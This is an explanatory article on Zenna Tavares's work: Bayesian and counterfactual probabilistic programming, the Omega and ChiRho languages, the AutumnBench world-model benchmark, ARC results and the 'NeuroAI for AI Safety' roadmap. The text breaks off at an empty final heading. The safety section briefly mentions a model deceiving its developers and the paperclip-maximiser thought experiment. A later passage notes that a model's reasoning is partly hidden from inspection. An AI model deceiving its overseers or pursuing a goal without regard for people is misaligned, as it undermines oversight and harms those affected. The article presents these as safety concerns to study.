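# Zenna Tavares on probabilistic reasoning and NeuroAI for AI safety

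## Who is Zenna Tavares, and what does it mean for a program to reason about probability and cause?

Zenna Tavares is a cognitive scientist and computer scientist who designs programming languages for reasoning about uncertainty and about cause and effect. He works in probabilistic programming, where a program makes random choices to describe how data could have arisen. Someone can run the program forward to simulate data, or start from observed data and infer which choices probably produced them. Tavares co-founded the nonprofit Basis Research Institute, which builds software of this kind, and co-wrote "NeuroAI for AI Safety", a 2024 roadmap on how neuroscience and cognitive science could help make AI safer.

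Tavares took his doctorate in the Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He wrote his thesis, *Imaginative reasoning in probabilistic programs* (2020), under the computer scientist Armando Solar-Lezama. He stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher with Solar-Lezama and also worked with Joshua Tenenbaum's computational cognitive science group, which studies human learning through mathematical models and behavioural experiments. He then moved to Columbia University, where he was an associate research scientist at the Data Science Institute and an innovation scholar at the Zuckerman Institute. Basis' *Our Mission* lists him as a co-founder and director alongside Eli Bingham, a co-creator of the probabilistic programming language Pyro.

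In his thesis, Tavares set out to investigate whether common-sense knowledge can take the form of programs, with imagination as a change to their structure, according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' announcement of his defence. On this view, imagining that a car had been going slower means changing one line of a program and running it again.

### Galileo's moon as a program

In a May 2021 talk at the Learning Salon, a discussion series, Tavares used the example of Galileo, who looked at the moon through a telescope and concluded that it was not a perfect sphere. Tavares considered this essentially Bayesian reasoning. A listener's notes on the talk, *Learning salon* (2021), sketch the program that Galileo might have had in his head. The program first picks a theory at random, either that the moon is smooth or that it is rugged. It then draws a colour for the sphere if the moon is smooth,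 or a relief of mountains and valleys if it is rugged. Finally, it renders the result as the picture an observer would see.

Any ordinary language with a random-number generator can make random choices. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, 2018) explains that a probabilistic language also has a command for conditioning, which means revising the probabilities in a model after an observation, by Bayes' rule. The programmer marks some output as observed, and the system works out what the random choices must have been like.

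Some invented numbers show the arithmetic. Suppose Galileo starts out 90% sure that the moon is smooth, and so gives a rugged moon 10%. The telescope then shows a jagged line between the moon's lit and dark parts. A rugged moon would produce such a line with probability 0.8. A smooth one would do so with probability 0.02, perhaps through a flaw in the lens. To get the new probability of a rugged moon, divide the probability of "rugged and jagged line" by the probability of a jagged line from either cause:

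(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.08 / 0.098 ≈ 0.82

One look raises the probability of the rugged theory from 10% to 82%. Seeing a second jagged line would raise it past 99%, if the errors in the two observations were independent. The result also depends on the starting probability. An observer who began 99% sure that the moon was smooth would reach only 29% for a rugged moon after the first look.

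The calculation doesn't explain where the two theories came from. A third theory, say a rugged moon under a shell of clear crystal, would stay at probability zero whatever the telescope showed, because the program never generates it. Participants in the salon pressed Tavares on much the same point. One objected that people somehow pick a theory from an infinite space, and that the core of human reasoning is the sophistication of a person's model of the world, which Tavares's account did not address. By the listener's account, Tavares agreed that existing formalisms come nowhere near explaining meaning, and Tenenbaum replied that inference and the origin of meaning are separate problems. That seems right, but it leaves the harder problem, the origin of meaning, open. Tavares had said in the talk that human reasoning remains far beyond any formalism.

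### Seeing, doing and imagining

Galileo could only observe the moon, but most decisions are about things people can change, and conditioning on observations is not enough for those. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three levels. An observational question is about what seeing one thing implies about another. An interventional question is about what would happen if someone acted to set a variable to a chosen value. A counterfactual question is about what would have happened in a particular past case if one thing had been different.

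An invented example separates them. Roads are icy on 30% of trips. Drivers go slowly on 80% of icy trips and on 20% of dry ones, and nothing except the road affects their choice. The chance of a crash depends on both road and speed. Over 10,000 trips this gives:

| Road and speed | Trips | Crash risk | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icy, slow | 2,400 | 0.20 | 480 |
| Icy, fast | 600 | 0.50 | 300 |
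| Dry, slow | 1,400 | 0.02 | 28 |
| Dry, fast | 5,600 | 0.05 | 280 |

An insurer's records would show that slow drivers crashed 508 times in 3,800 trips, about 13%, while fast drivers crashed 580 times in 6,200 trips, about 9%. Slow driving is safer on both icy and ice-free roads, but it looks more dangerous overall because 63% of slow trips are on ice, compared with 10% of fast ones.

Now force the speed. If every car had a device that held it to a low speed, the roads would be as icy as before, and each risk should count in proportion to how common that road is overall:

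- everyone slow: 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.074, or 7.4%
- everyone fast: 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.185, or 18.5%

The ranking has reversed. Pearl writes the forced version as P(crash | do(slow)) to distinguish it from P(crash | slow). The sum above is his adjustment formula for a case where one known factor, here the ice, influences both the action and the outcome. More records of the same kind would never close the gap between 13% and 7.4%. Someone has to either assume that ice affects speed, and not the other way round, or run the experiment.

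The counterfactual question is whether a particular driver who went fast and crashed would also have crashed at low speed. To answer it, we give every trip a hidden number between 0 and 1, called its luck, and a crash happens whenever the luck is below the risk. The evidence is that her trip was one of the 580 fast crashes. Of these, 300 were on ice, where the luck must have been below 0.50, and 280 were on dry roads, where it must have been below 0.05. We then change the speed to slow and keep the road and the luck the same. On ice, she would still crash if her luck was below 0.20, which is true for two fifths of the 300, or 120. On dry roads, she would still crash if it was below 0.02, which is again two fifths, or 112. The probability that she would still have crashed is therefore 232 out of 580, or 40%.

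The answer depends on keeping the same luck. If the program drew fresh luck for the imagined trip, the answer would fall to about 11%, but that would describe a different trip on a similar road. Even with the luck held fixed, the 40% figure assumes that luck bad enough for a crash at low speed would also cause one at high speed. Other hidden mechanisms could produce exactly the same crash rates, in the records and in any experiment, and give any answer from 0 to 40%. Pearl makes the general point with drug trials, where nobody can rerun the trial on the same patients without the drug. A counterfactual therefore always depends on a claim about mechanism, which a program can put in writing so that people can dispute it.

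### What Omega added

Researchers could already compute counterfactuals from simple causal diagrams. The standard method, Pearl's twin network, makes two copies of the model, one for the actual world and one for the imagined world, which share the same background facts. *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* (2026) describes it as a prevailing approach in ProbLog, a logic-based probabilistic language. But causal diagrams correspond to programs without loops or branches, which rules out most simulations. For richer programs, people built the second copy by hand. *MultiVerse* (2019), which presents a rival system, describes existing methods of this sort as redundant and criticizes them for forcing users to modify their models.

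Tavares's answer is the language Omega. *A Language for Counterfactual Generative Models* (Tavares, Koppel and colleagues, 2021) added a "do" operator to Omega that can change any named variable in a program. A programmer can then write a counterfactual in one line, as the outcome with a variable changed by "do", given the evidence. The evidence refers to the unchanged outcome, so what actually happened informs the estimate of what would have happened. In one of the paper's small examples, a player picks 1, a whole number from 0 to 6 is drawn with each equally likely, and the player wins if the two numbers are within 1 of each other. The player loses, and the program computes the probability that picking 4 would have won. Losing with a 1 means the draw was 3, 4, 5 or 6, and a 4 wins against 3, 4 and 5, so the probability is three quarters.

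Counterfactual questions are difficult because they require changing a value that later steps have already used. Suppose a program sets x to 0 and then sets y equal to x, and we ask what y would have been had x been 1. Most languages compute y immediately and store 0, so changing x afterward has no effect on y. Omega stores the instructions for computing y, along with the context in which they were defined, and computes the value only when it is needed, so a change to x carries through to everything that depends on it. Tavares and his coauthors also proved that no local rewriting could replace the "do" operator, by finding two expressions that behave identically in every program without "do" but differently in one program with it.

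Their main example is a traffic accident. An expert witness has one frame of camera footage, in which a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle. The program contains the physics of the car, a driver who brakes on seeing the pedestrian, and a renderer that turns the scene into an image. Conditioning on the frame and on the crash gives a range of likely speeds. Setting the speed to the legal limit then gives the counterfactual, in which the driver would very probably still have crashed. A further one-line query computes what would have happened if the obstacle had been moved instead.

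The driving example demonstrates well how much the notation can express, but it is weak evidence about real accidents because the scene is simulated and the programmers chose the rule for the driver's behaviour. The paper's other cases are similar. One uses a neural network trained on glucose readings to explore whether eating earlier would have prevented a diabetic patient's episode of low blood sugar. Another uses made-up migration data for a border between fictional islands. According to the paper, Omega calculates the consequences of a causal model but does not discover the model from data. It also cannot intervene on a quantity that the programmer never named or that is inaccessible inside a function.

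### Fairness as something to condition on

In *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference*, Tavares, Zhang and colleagues (2019) used an earlier version of Omega for a different purpose, conditioning on facts about probabilities themselves. Their main example is a classifier that decides who gets a job offer. One standard of fairness, equality of opportunity, requires qualified people from a majority and a minority group to have nearly the same chance of an offer. If the ratio of those chances can be at most 1.2, for example, a classifier that makes offers to 60% of the qualified majority and 45% of the qualified minority fails, because 60/45 is 1.33.

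Checking a finished classifier in this way is easy. Finding a fair one inside a probabilistic program was awkward, because a program can condition only on things that vary, and the chance of an offer is a single fixed number. The solution is to treat the classifier's internal settings as uncertain. Different settings give each group different chances of an offer, so the program can condition on the ratio between the groups' chances staying under the limit. The result is a distribution over fair classifiers. The same method also produced a classifier that resists adversarial inputs, which are small changes to the data designed to fool it.

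Equality of opportunity compares groups, but Tavares later described a goal more focused on individuals. In a 2022 profile by the Columbia University Data Science Institute, he said he aimed to build systems that "assess and synthesize causally fair, including counterfactually fair" models for settings such as job applications and financial assistance. A decision about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group, with everything that does not depend on the group held fixed. Like the question about the crashed driver, this is a counterfactual question, and it has the same weakness because its answer depends on a causal model. Here the model must describe how group membership shapes schooling, work history and other factors, and people who disagree about it will disagree about what is fair. Omega can express the question, but neither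 of the two Omega papers builds such a model for real applicants.

### Why exact answers are usually out of reach

The moon example required a sum over two cases, and the roads example required a sum over four. A program with 50 yes-or-no choices can require a sum over more than a quadrillion. Van de Meent and colleagues illustrate this problem using Captchas, the distorted strings that websites use to tell people from bots. A program that draws Captchas is short, and conditioning it on an image should reveal the string. But six characters drawn from 62 letters and digits allow about 57 billion strings, and the denominator of Bayes' rule is a sum over all of them, before counting any of the distortions. With continuous quantities, the sum becomes an integral, which usually has no formula.

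*Scaling Exact Inference for Discrete Probabilistic Programs* (2020) proves that exact inference is PSPACE-hard even for programs built from yes-or-no variables, so computer scientists expect no fast method that works for every program. A program's structure can make inference much easier, though. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2026), in *Fixed-Parameter Tractable Inference for Discrete Probabilistic Programs, via String Diagram Algebraisation*, give a method whose running time grows only polynomially, for any fixed precision, when the dependencies within each function are close to a tree and the observed event is not extremely improbable.

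There is a stronger barrier for continuous quantities. In *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*, Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010) construct a model that a computer can simulate but whose conditional probabilities no computer can calculate, because they would reveal which programs eventually halt. They also show that conditioning becomes computable again when measurements carry independent, sufficiently smooth noise. Real instruments are noisy, so the result limits what a universal inference engine can compute more than it limits everyday statistics.

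In practice, people sample, most simply by running the program many times and keeping the runs that match the observation. In the moon example, about one run in ten produces a jagged line, and about 82% of those have a rugged moon. This method quickly becomes impractical when the cause is rare. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg give the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a patient with one positive and one negative test. With the error rates in their example, about one run in 50 matches the two results, but only one run in a million both matches them and has the disease.

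Tavares's main contribution here is a method for sampling under logical constraints, which Tavares, Burroni and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Predicate Exchange*. Some knowledge is easier to state as a rule than to build into a simulation, such as that solid objects do not overlap, or that a patient's glucose fell below the danger line at some point. A rule is either true or false, so when a simulation run breaks it, the sampler has no information about which changes would bring the run closer to obeying it. Predicate exchange replaces true or false with a score between 0 and 1 that falls as the violation grows. Suppose the rule is that x must be less than y, and a run has x at 0.9 and y at 0.2, a gap of 0.7. The score is e^(−0.7²/α), where α is an adjustable "temperature". This gives 0.61 at a temperature of 1 and less than 0.01 at a temperature of 0.1. A run that obeys the rule scores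 1 at every temperature.

The method runs several samplers at once, and they occasionally swap places. Hot samplers penalize violations of the rule only lightly, so they explore widely, while cold ones search closely around the solutions. At the end, the method discards every sample that still breaks the rule. The remaining samples then follow the exact distribution, provided the samplers have run for long enough.

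That last step fails when the rule is an exact equality between continuous quantities, because practically no run satisfies one. The method then skips the step and gives an approximate result. Omega's traffic accident example requires such an equality between the rendered image and the camera's frame.

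## What is Basis building, and what have its experiments shown?

Tavares now works on these ideas mainly through Basis, a US 501(c)(3) nonprofit he co-founded with Bingham and the neuroscientist Emily Mackevicius. Basis has two goals, which it expects to reinforce each other. One is to understand and build intelligence, by working out the mathematical principles of reasoning and learning and writing software that follows them. The other is to help society solve problems that now seem intractable. Mackevicius leads a group that studies collaboration and records how animals forage together in places from New York City to Arctic Alaska.

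Basis' work rests on the belief, stated in *Our work*, that a few fundamental principles of reasoning are enough to solve problems in general, even complex ones. It looks for those principles in programming languages, compilers and databases, and uses deep learning in a supporting role, to compute approximate answers at scale.

Basis tests its tools on practical problems with outside experts. In biology, for example, the most powerful measurements usually destroy the cell, so researchers can't measure the same cell this way both before and after it becomes a tumour. Basis wants to combine partial knowledge of causes into a model of what the second measurement would have shown. As with the crashed driver, the model can realistically only narrow down the possibilities.

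### Causal questions in an everyday language

Basis's best-known software is probably ChiRho, which extends Pyro to handle causal questions. *Pyro*, by Bingham, Chen and colleagues, describes a language built on Python and the deep learning library PyTorch. Its main method, stochastic variational inference, searches a family of simple distributions for the one closest to the true answer, which avoids the enormous sums of exact inference. Deep learning software already does this kind of optimization quickly, so Pyro can handle large datasets, but the answer can be no better than the best distribution in the family.

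With ChiRho, a policymaker could estimate how many COVID-19 hospitalizations would follow a national mask mandate. They could also ask a counterfactual question, such as how many people would have caught the virus last month under a mandate, given that 100,000 actually did. The programmer writes an ordinary Pyro model and names the variable to change. ChiRho then in effect automates the twin network by running the actual and imagined worlds side by side, as slices of the same arrays, with the same random background factors.

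Basis' motive, according to its paper *Causal probabilistic programming without tears*, is that research on causal inference is fragmented and hard for non-experts to use. Building ChiRho on Pyro helps with that. *Typed abstractions for causal probabilistic programming* attributes ChiRho's speed to its close fit with Pyro and PyTorch, but criticizes it for tying the causal machinery too closely to the internals of both, and so rebuilds the core design in Haskell. The criticism is fair, because Basis wants to state its principles in their most general and reusable form.

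### Worlds written as programs

Omega and ChiRho still need somebody to write the model, so they don't answer the objection from the Learning Salon. Project MARA (Modeling, Abstraction, and Reasoning Agents) is Basis's attempt to have machines write the model. Archana Warrier, a research trainee whom Tavares advises, describes the goal as systems that make everyday scientific discoveries by experimenting and reasoning abstractly. Basis takes inspiration from children, who predict, revise their beliefs and gather what they learn into theories. It wants systems to write programs that explain what they observe. It also wants them to invent the languages for those programs, because the language determines which theories are short enough to find.

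Basis does much of this work in Autumn, a small language for describing worlds made of coloured squares on a grid. A program lists the kinds of object, where each object starts, and what it does if left alone. It then gives rules of the form "when this happens, change that". A player sees only the colours and nothing else in the program.

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a treasure hunt on a five-by-five grid. The arrow keys move a grey probe, and clicking on a buried treasure reveals it. A blue bar shows the distance from the probe to the nearest treasure, with some random error. The program takes about 25 lines. A player who doesn't know the rules has to work out what the bar means. The player can then infer that if the bar keeps shrinking as the probe moves away from every visible treasure, there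 must be another one nearby.

Ria Das, Tenenbaum, Solar-Lezama and Tavares introduced Autumn in a 2023 paper, *Combining functional and automata synthesis to discover causal reactive programs*, along with an algorithm that recovers a program from a recording of someone playing it. The algorithm alternates between looking for rules that explain each change from what is visible on the grid and, when no such rule exists, adding a hidden variable and working out what changes it. For example, if a click adds a red square at one moment and a blue one at another, though the grid looks the same both times, the algorithm might add a switch that the up arrow flips. It recovered 27 of 30 test programs, and 21 of 27 from a collection of games that other researchers had written.

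That is a strong result for a method whose output a person can read line by line, but the algorithm had a lot of help. Its language already contained objects, movement and clicks, so the search started with roughly the right vocabulary. It also learned from recordings of people's play rather than choosing its own experiments. MARA is meant to remove both kinds of help.

### Writing the rule or guessing the answer

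Tavares and several Basis colleagues also worked on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after an unstated change, and asks for the "after" grid that matches a new "before" grid. A solver can use induction, which means finding a program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid and running it on the new one. It can also use transduction, which means predicting the missing grid directly without stating a rule.

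In the 2024 paper *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Wen-Ding Li, Keya Hu and colleagues, including Tavares, trained one neural network to write programs (induction) and another to predict grids (transduction), using the same architecture and training puzzles. The two networks solved different sets of puzzles. Induction did better when a puzzle needed exact computation, such as counting, or several ideas in sequence. Transduction did better when the pattern was perceptual and hard to put into code, such as cleaning up a noisy picture.

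Another advantage of induction is that its output can be checked. A program that reproduces all the example pairs is probably right, but a predicted grid can't be tested this way. The combined system therefore used a program if it found one that fitted the examples, and otherwise used prediction. It solved about 57% of the public evaluation puzzles, close to the roughly 60% that an average person solves, and the paper won first prize in that year's ARC Prize paper awards. Human scores depend on who is tested, though. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

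The 57% score has since been far surpassed. ARC Prize's *Results* list OpenAI's GPT-6.2, from November 2026, at 98.5% on the original puzzles and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, their harder successor. The finding that the two methods fail on different puzzles is more durable, since it suggests that a good reasoner should be able to use both.

### A test of whether a learner understands a world

ARC puzzles are static, so they can't test whether a learner knows how to experiment. Most interactive benchmarks reward winning, which a learner can do by memorizing good moves without understanding why they work. Warrier and colleagues, with Tavares as senior adviser, designed a protocol called WorldTest to avoid both problems.

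A learner first explores a world with no goal or score. It can restart the world at any time and decides when to stop. It then takes a test in an altered version of that world, knowing the type of test in advance but not the details. Only its behaviour in the test is scored, so the same test works for a person, a language model or a program synthesizer, whatever form their knowledge takes.

AutumnBench applies this protocol to 43 Autumn worlds, with three tests for each, or 129 in all:

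- In masked-frame prediction, the learner watches a recording in which part of the grid is covered toward the end, and picks what is under the cover from six options.
- In change detection, one rule of the world changes partway through, and the learner has to say when. The right answer is the first frame that the original program could not have produced.
- In planning, the learner has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement.

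The study recruited 517 people. Its first version, in October 2025, compared them with three models, and the version that the machine learning conference ICML accepted in 2026 includes several more. The human baseline is 90.2%. The models scored as follows:

| Learner | Overall | Masked frame | Change detection | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.9% | 44.2% | 19.8% | 55.8% |
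| o3 | 27.5% | 27.9% | 22.2% | 32.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 25.6% | 30.2% | 9.5% | 34.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.9% | 25.6% | 20.3% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.4% | 25.6% | 11.6% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15.7% | 19.5% | 7.7% | 20.9% |
| Random choices | – | 16.7% | – | 39.9% |

In the last row, an agent that pressed keys at random reached the planning goal about 40% of the time, more often than every model except Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison is hardly fair, because the random agent had up to 1,000 steps to reach the goal, but it shows that some of the planning tasks require very little understanding. Random play solved nine of the 43 tasks every time and never solved 13 of them.

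### What the models did wrong

Warrier and colleagues attribute the gap to poor experiments and a failure to revise beliefs. Their evidence on experiments is mostly about restarts. They compared each learner's moves just before and just after a restart, on a scale where 1 means an identical replay. People averaged 0.64, while the models ranged from 0.19 for o3 to 0.36 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. After restarting, people seem to repeat nearly the same sequence with one thing changed, which is how an experimenter isolates a cause. The models also restarted less often and rarely chose to do nothing and watch.

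Claude 4 Sonnet's notes on one world suggest why doing nothing can be informative. The world was a 16-by-16 grid with one blue square. After trying the arrow keys, the model wrote that the left key moved the square right and the other three keys moved it left. To check whether the world changed by itself, it used a command meant for stepping through recordings, and it concluded that nothing moved on its own. Its exploration notes never mention using the "do nothing" action, which lets a turn pass. In the test recording, the square moved on turns when nobody had pressed anything, and the benchmark labels this world as random and as changing by itself. So the model may have mistaken random drift for the effect of the keys, and a few turns of doing nothing might have exposed the mistake.

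But poor exploration can't fully explain the models' low scores. People triggered 92.5% of a world's rules at least once, and the models triggered between 69% and 83%. Models that had seen at least two thirds of the rules still scored below 30% in most cases, and within each model the correlation between the share of rules triggered and the score was modest, at 0.4 or less. Much of the failure must therefore come from how the models used what they had seen. The paper reports that they often kept to a rule from the exploration phase even after noting that the test contradicted it, though it supports this with example traces rather than a count.

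The researchers built an agent that had the true Autumn program for every world, and it also scored below the human baseline on all three kinds of test. This suggests that the benchmark measures more than the quality of an agent's world model. Some of the shortfall comes from the agent's simple methods, such as a planner that capped its search depth at 10. Still, the result means that MARA needs a way to do inference with a program as well as a way to discover it.

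### How large is the gap?

The 90.2% for humans is based on the 80th percentile of 20 people's scores on each problem, not their average. The researchers chose this measure because online participants vary greatly in effort, and they wanted to know what a person can do when trying seriously. Each model had only one run per problem. On a yes-or-no problem, humans get full marks if just five of the 20 people succeed. If every person had a 30% chance on every such problem, the human baseline would be more than 75%, while a model with the same ability would score about 30%. Real participants may well have done much better than that, but we can't tell much from the size of the gap without their average score or 20 runs of each model.

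Single runs are also noisy. On a subset of eight worlds, Claude 4 Sonnet's score ranged from 6% to 26% depending on the wording of the prompt. That range is large for a subset where the best score was 26%, though the paper treats such differences as modest.

Scores rose with the models' cost in 25 of the 43 worlds and stayed flat or fell in the other 18, and the paper infers that more computing power alone can't fix the models' reasoning. This inference also needs care, because it rests on comparing expensive and cheap models from different companies, not on giving one model more time to think and measuring the change. Claude Opus 4.6 later beat the previous best score by 12 points under the same protocol, although every model still scored zero on every test in 12 worlds.

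### Interactive puzzles in 2026

Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, is the newest model with an AutumnBench score in the paper. The closest evidence on later models comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions in which a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found much the same failures in these two models from spring 2026, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Opus 4.7 would notice what a key did but not use that to work out how the game worked. In one case it won the first level with a false idea of what clicking did, then got stuck on the second level because it kept the same idea. This independent evidence supports both Basis's diagnosis of that generation of models and its decision not to treat winning as proof of understanding.

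Later models overcame these failures. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% in July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30% later that month, and GPT-6 reached 99.95% in September. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this respect.

How GPT-6 Astra played matters for Basis's bet. It kept notes on the objects, rules and planned moves in a compact code of its own. When it could also run software, it wrote a separate solver for each part of a game and checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several similar outside systems, in which a language model writes the game's rules as a program, tests the program against the record of play and plans with it. Their self-reported scores on the public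 games range from 20% to 100%, so writing a program doesn't guarantee success.

This looks a lot like what MARA set out to build, a learner that writes programs to explain its world and invents the notation for them. It supports the idea that programs make good world models. But it weakens the case that building such a learner requires a new foundation of explicit principles, since GPT-6 Astra is a large general-purpose neural network. Some of its reasoning is also hidden from inspection. At the highest effort setting, it scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its visible notes. With OpenAI's own setup, which also preserves hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, it scored 98.6%.

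Newer models would very likely do far better on AutumnBench too, at least on planning and prediction. Their performance on change detection is less certain. It was the weakest test for most of the models, Claude Opus 4.6 did no better on it than o3, and ARC-AGI-3 has no close equivalent. ARC-AGI-3 games are also fully deterministic, whereas 17 of the 43 Autumn worlds involve chance, so a learner in those worlds has to distinguish a changed rule from a chance event.

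## How does "NeuroAI for AI Safety" say neuroscience could make AI safer?

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) is a roadmap that assesses proposals ranging from copying the visual system to simulating an entire brain. Tavares and three of his Basis colleagues wrote it with a wider group of researchers. The roadmap came from the Amaranth Foundation, a philanthropy that funds neuroscience and longevity research, where lead author Patrick Mineault works.

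The first version, from November 2024, had fourteen authors and covered seven proposals. In April 2025, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador joined them and added an eighth, an "evolutionary curriculum" for AI. Tavares is a co-author of the whole roadmap, but he is listed as a contributor only to the chapter on cognitive architectures, so the other proposals are not good evidence of his views.

### The argument

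The case for learning from the brain has three premises:

1. Humans are the only known agents with general intelligence, and they often behave safely. They cope with unfamiliar situations, explore without destroying themselves, understand what others mean, and cooperate.
2. These abilities come from the brain's structure and its ways of learning.
3. Researchers who understand such an ability can copy it into a machine and leave out the rest of human nature.

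The claim about the brain is only partly true of cooperation. "NeuroAI for AI Safety" acknowledges that human societies also encourage helpful conduct and discourage harm. Someone who behaves well among police, neighbours and rivals of similar strength might behave worse without them, and a powerful AI might have no equals to restrain it.

The roadmap divides technical safety into three parts, following a 2018 framework from DeepMind. Robustness means coping with the unexpected. A network that lacks it may label a photo of a chihuahua "microwave" after a change too small for a person to notice. Specification means getting a system to pursue what people meant. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the whole world, including its builders, into paperclips. Assurance means being able to check a system. For example, if a model gives a false answer,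 its developers would like to look inside to learn whether it lacks the knowledge, is repeating a common mistake or is deceiving them.

"NeuroAI for AI Safety" also uses the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis. The computational level is the problem the brain solves, the algorithmic level is the procedure it uses, and the implementation level is the cells that carry out the procedure. In learning from reward, for example, the problem is to find out which actions lead to reward. One procedure is to compare each reward with the expected one and adjust the expectation by part of the difference. Dopamine neurons seem to signal that difference, since their firing changes when a reward is unexpected or an expected one fails to arrive.

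The choice of level determines what engineers copy from the brain. Simulating every cell is far off and would be very inefficient, but copying only the problem the brain solves or the procedure it uses might omit whatever makes the brain robust. "NeuroAI for AI Safety" therefore recommends working at all three levels.

### Eight ways to borrow from the brain

The two most ambitious proposals would simulate a whole mind, so they could serve all three parts of safety. One is an embodied digital twin, a neural network that learns to predict brain activity and behaviour and then controls a virtual body. Researchers have trained a network to move a virtual rat the way real rats move, and its internal activity resembled activity in the rats' own control circuits. Foresight Institute, another funder, invites proposals for similar "lo-fi" brain emulations, which imitate human thinking without copying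 the brain's full structure.

A biophysically detailed model would instead start from the connectome, the map of the brain's wiring, and add the electrical and chemical behaviour of its neurons. Volunteers and experts spent 33 person-years checking the connectome of an adult fruit fly. Mineault and colleagues extrapolate that mapping a human brain with electron microscopes would cost $20 trillion to $59 trillion. They think optical methods could bring this below $1 billion within ten years, if those methods remove the need for human checking. Even then, the map might not show the strength of the connections or the rules by which they change.

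To help with specification, "NeuroAI for AI Safety" also proposes working out the brain's loss functions and rewards, the quantities that guide its learning, and giving AI the desirable ones. Many human rewards shrink as a need is met, as the reward of water does for someone who has just drunk. An AI whose reward for each extra paperclip shrank in the same way would probably stop before it had used up the world's resources. But food never completely loses its appeal, and some researchers speculate that the brain treats money like food. The brain's goals are also hard to identify, because networks trained for different goals can predict brain activity equally well. In one study, a network trained to predict the next word and a network trained to translate German into English were equally good at predicting how the brains of people who spoke only English responded to podcasts.

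Zador's evolutionary curriculum would train AI agents by imitating how brains evolved. The agents would first learn to move, then to combine their senses, deal with predators, cooperate and use tools. Between generations, an algorithm would compress what they had learned into a small artificial genome, so that mostly general lessons survive. Zador expects these agents to make fewer "alien errors", such as calling a cow on sand a camel, and to balance competing goals better, which would help with robustness and specification.

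He illustrates the value of stages with a search through 20 yes-or-no choices, which allow about a million paths. Four waypoints would divide the search into five parts of 16 paths each, or 80 in all. But this reduction depends on knowing the right waypoints and recognizing when a system has reached one. Evolutionary history is only a rough guide to either.

"NeuroAI for AI Safety" suggests using neuroscientists' methods for studying neurons to improve assurance. Researchers have found curve detectors in an image network by showing it curves at many angles, much as neuroscientists test cells in the visual cortex, and then built a similar detector by hand. The paper acknowledges that AI researchers may already have absorbed many of these insights. Many of neuroscientists' methods are designed for noisy, partial recordings, whereas AI researchers can read every unit exactly. Tavares and five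 co-authors also propose better cognitive architectures, which are formal theories of the mind whose parts people could inspect one at a time.

The remaining two proposals, models of the senses and fine-tuning on brain data, already have experiments that give some idea of whether they work.

### Can a network inherit the brain's robustness?

The best defence against altered images like the chihuahua is adversarial training, in which developers attack a network while training it and teach it the right answers. On a standard set of small images, the most robust networks took about as much computing power to train as GPT-3.5 and still did worse than people. Copying a visual system that already resists such attacks might be a shortcut.

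The first step is a sensory digital twin, a network that predicts how neurons respond to images. It has a shared core, which processes the image, and a separate readout for each neuron, which turns the core's output into a predicted firing rate. Mineault and colleagues combined results from ten studies to estimate how much recording this requires. They fitted the formula

FEVE = σ(a log t + c)

where FEVE is the share of the explainable variation in the neurons' responses that the model predicts. The recording time is t, the constants a and c come from the data, and σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Because time enters as a logarithm, progress along the curve requires multiplying the recording time, not adding a fixed number of hours.

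To reach 80%, researchers would need about 3 hours of recording in macaque V1, the first visual area of the cortex, 8 hours in mouse V1 and 26 hours in macaque V4, a later area. A single session with current probes lasts 3 to 4 hours. Pooling data from several animals can greatly reduce the recording time needed. With a core trained on eight mice, 16 minutes of recording from a new mouse did as well as 76 minutes without it. These figures are a best case because the test images generally resembled the training images, and safety depends on performance on unfamiliar ones.

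A model that predicts neural activity well is not necessarily robust. "NeuroAI for AI Safety" reports no known case of someone training a network simply to imitate neural data at scale and then attacking it. Several teams had used neural data to shape networks that classify images, and reported accuracy gains of 9% to 37% on attacked or degraded images. One team gained about 21% with recordings from only 188 macaque neurons. But most of these studies compared their networks with undefended ones, which are easy to beat.

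For a fairer comparison, Mineault and colleagues ran simulations that used a robust network in place of the brain to train a student network. On the smallest dataset, a student that learned only the teacher's labels got 45% of attacked examples right. A student that also matched the teacher's internal activity got 62%, and one trained with adversarial training got 68%. Adding activity matching to adversarial training improved accuracy by at most one percentage point, a gain developers could also get by roughly doubling their computing power.

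In a further simulation, the benefit shrank and eventually disappeared as the teacher's activity became noisier. Real neurons are noisy, and researchers can record only a small share of them, so a brain would probably be a worse teacher than this network. "NeuroAI for AI Safety" calls the direct path from neural data to robust AI "rather narrow". More promising approaches, according to the paper, are using digital twins to filter out the noise, recording how brains respond to adversarial images, and finding principles that could inspire new algorithms.

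### What do brain scans add to training?

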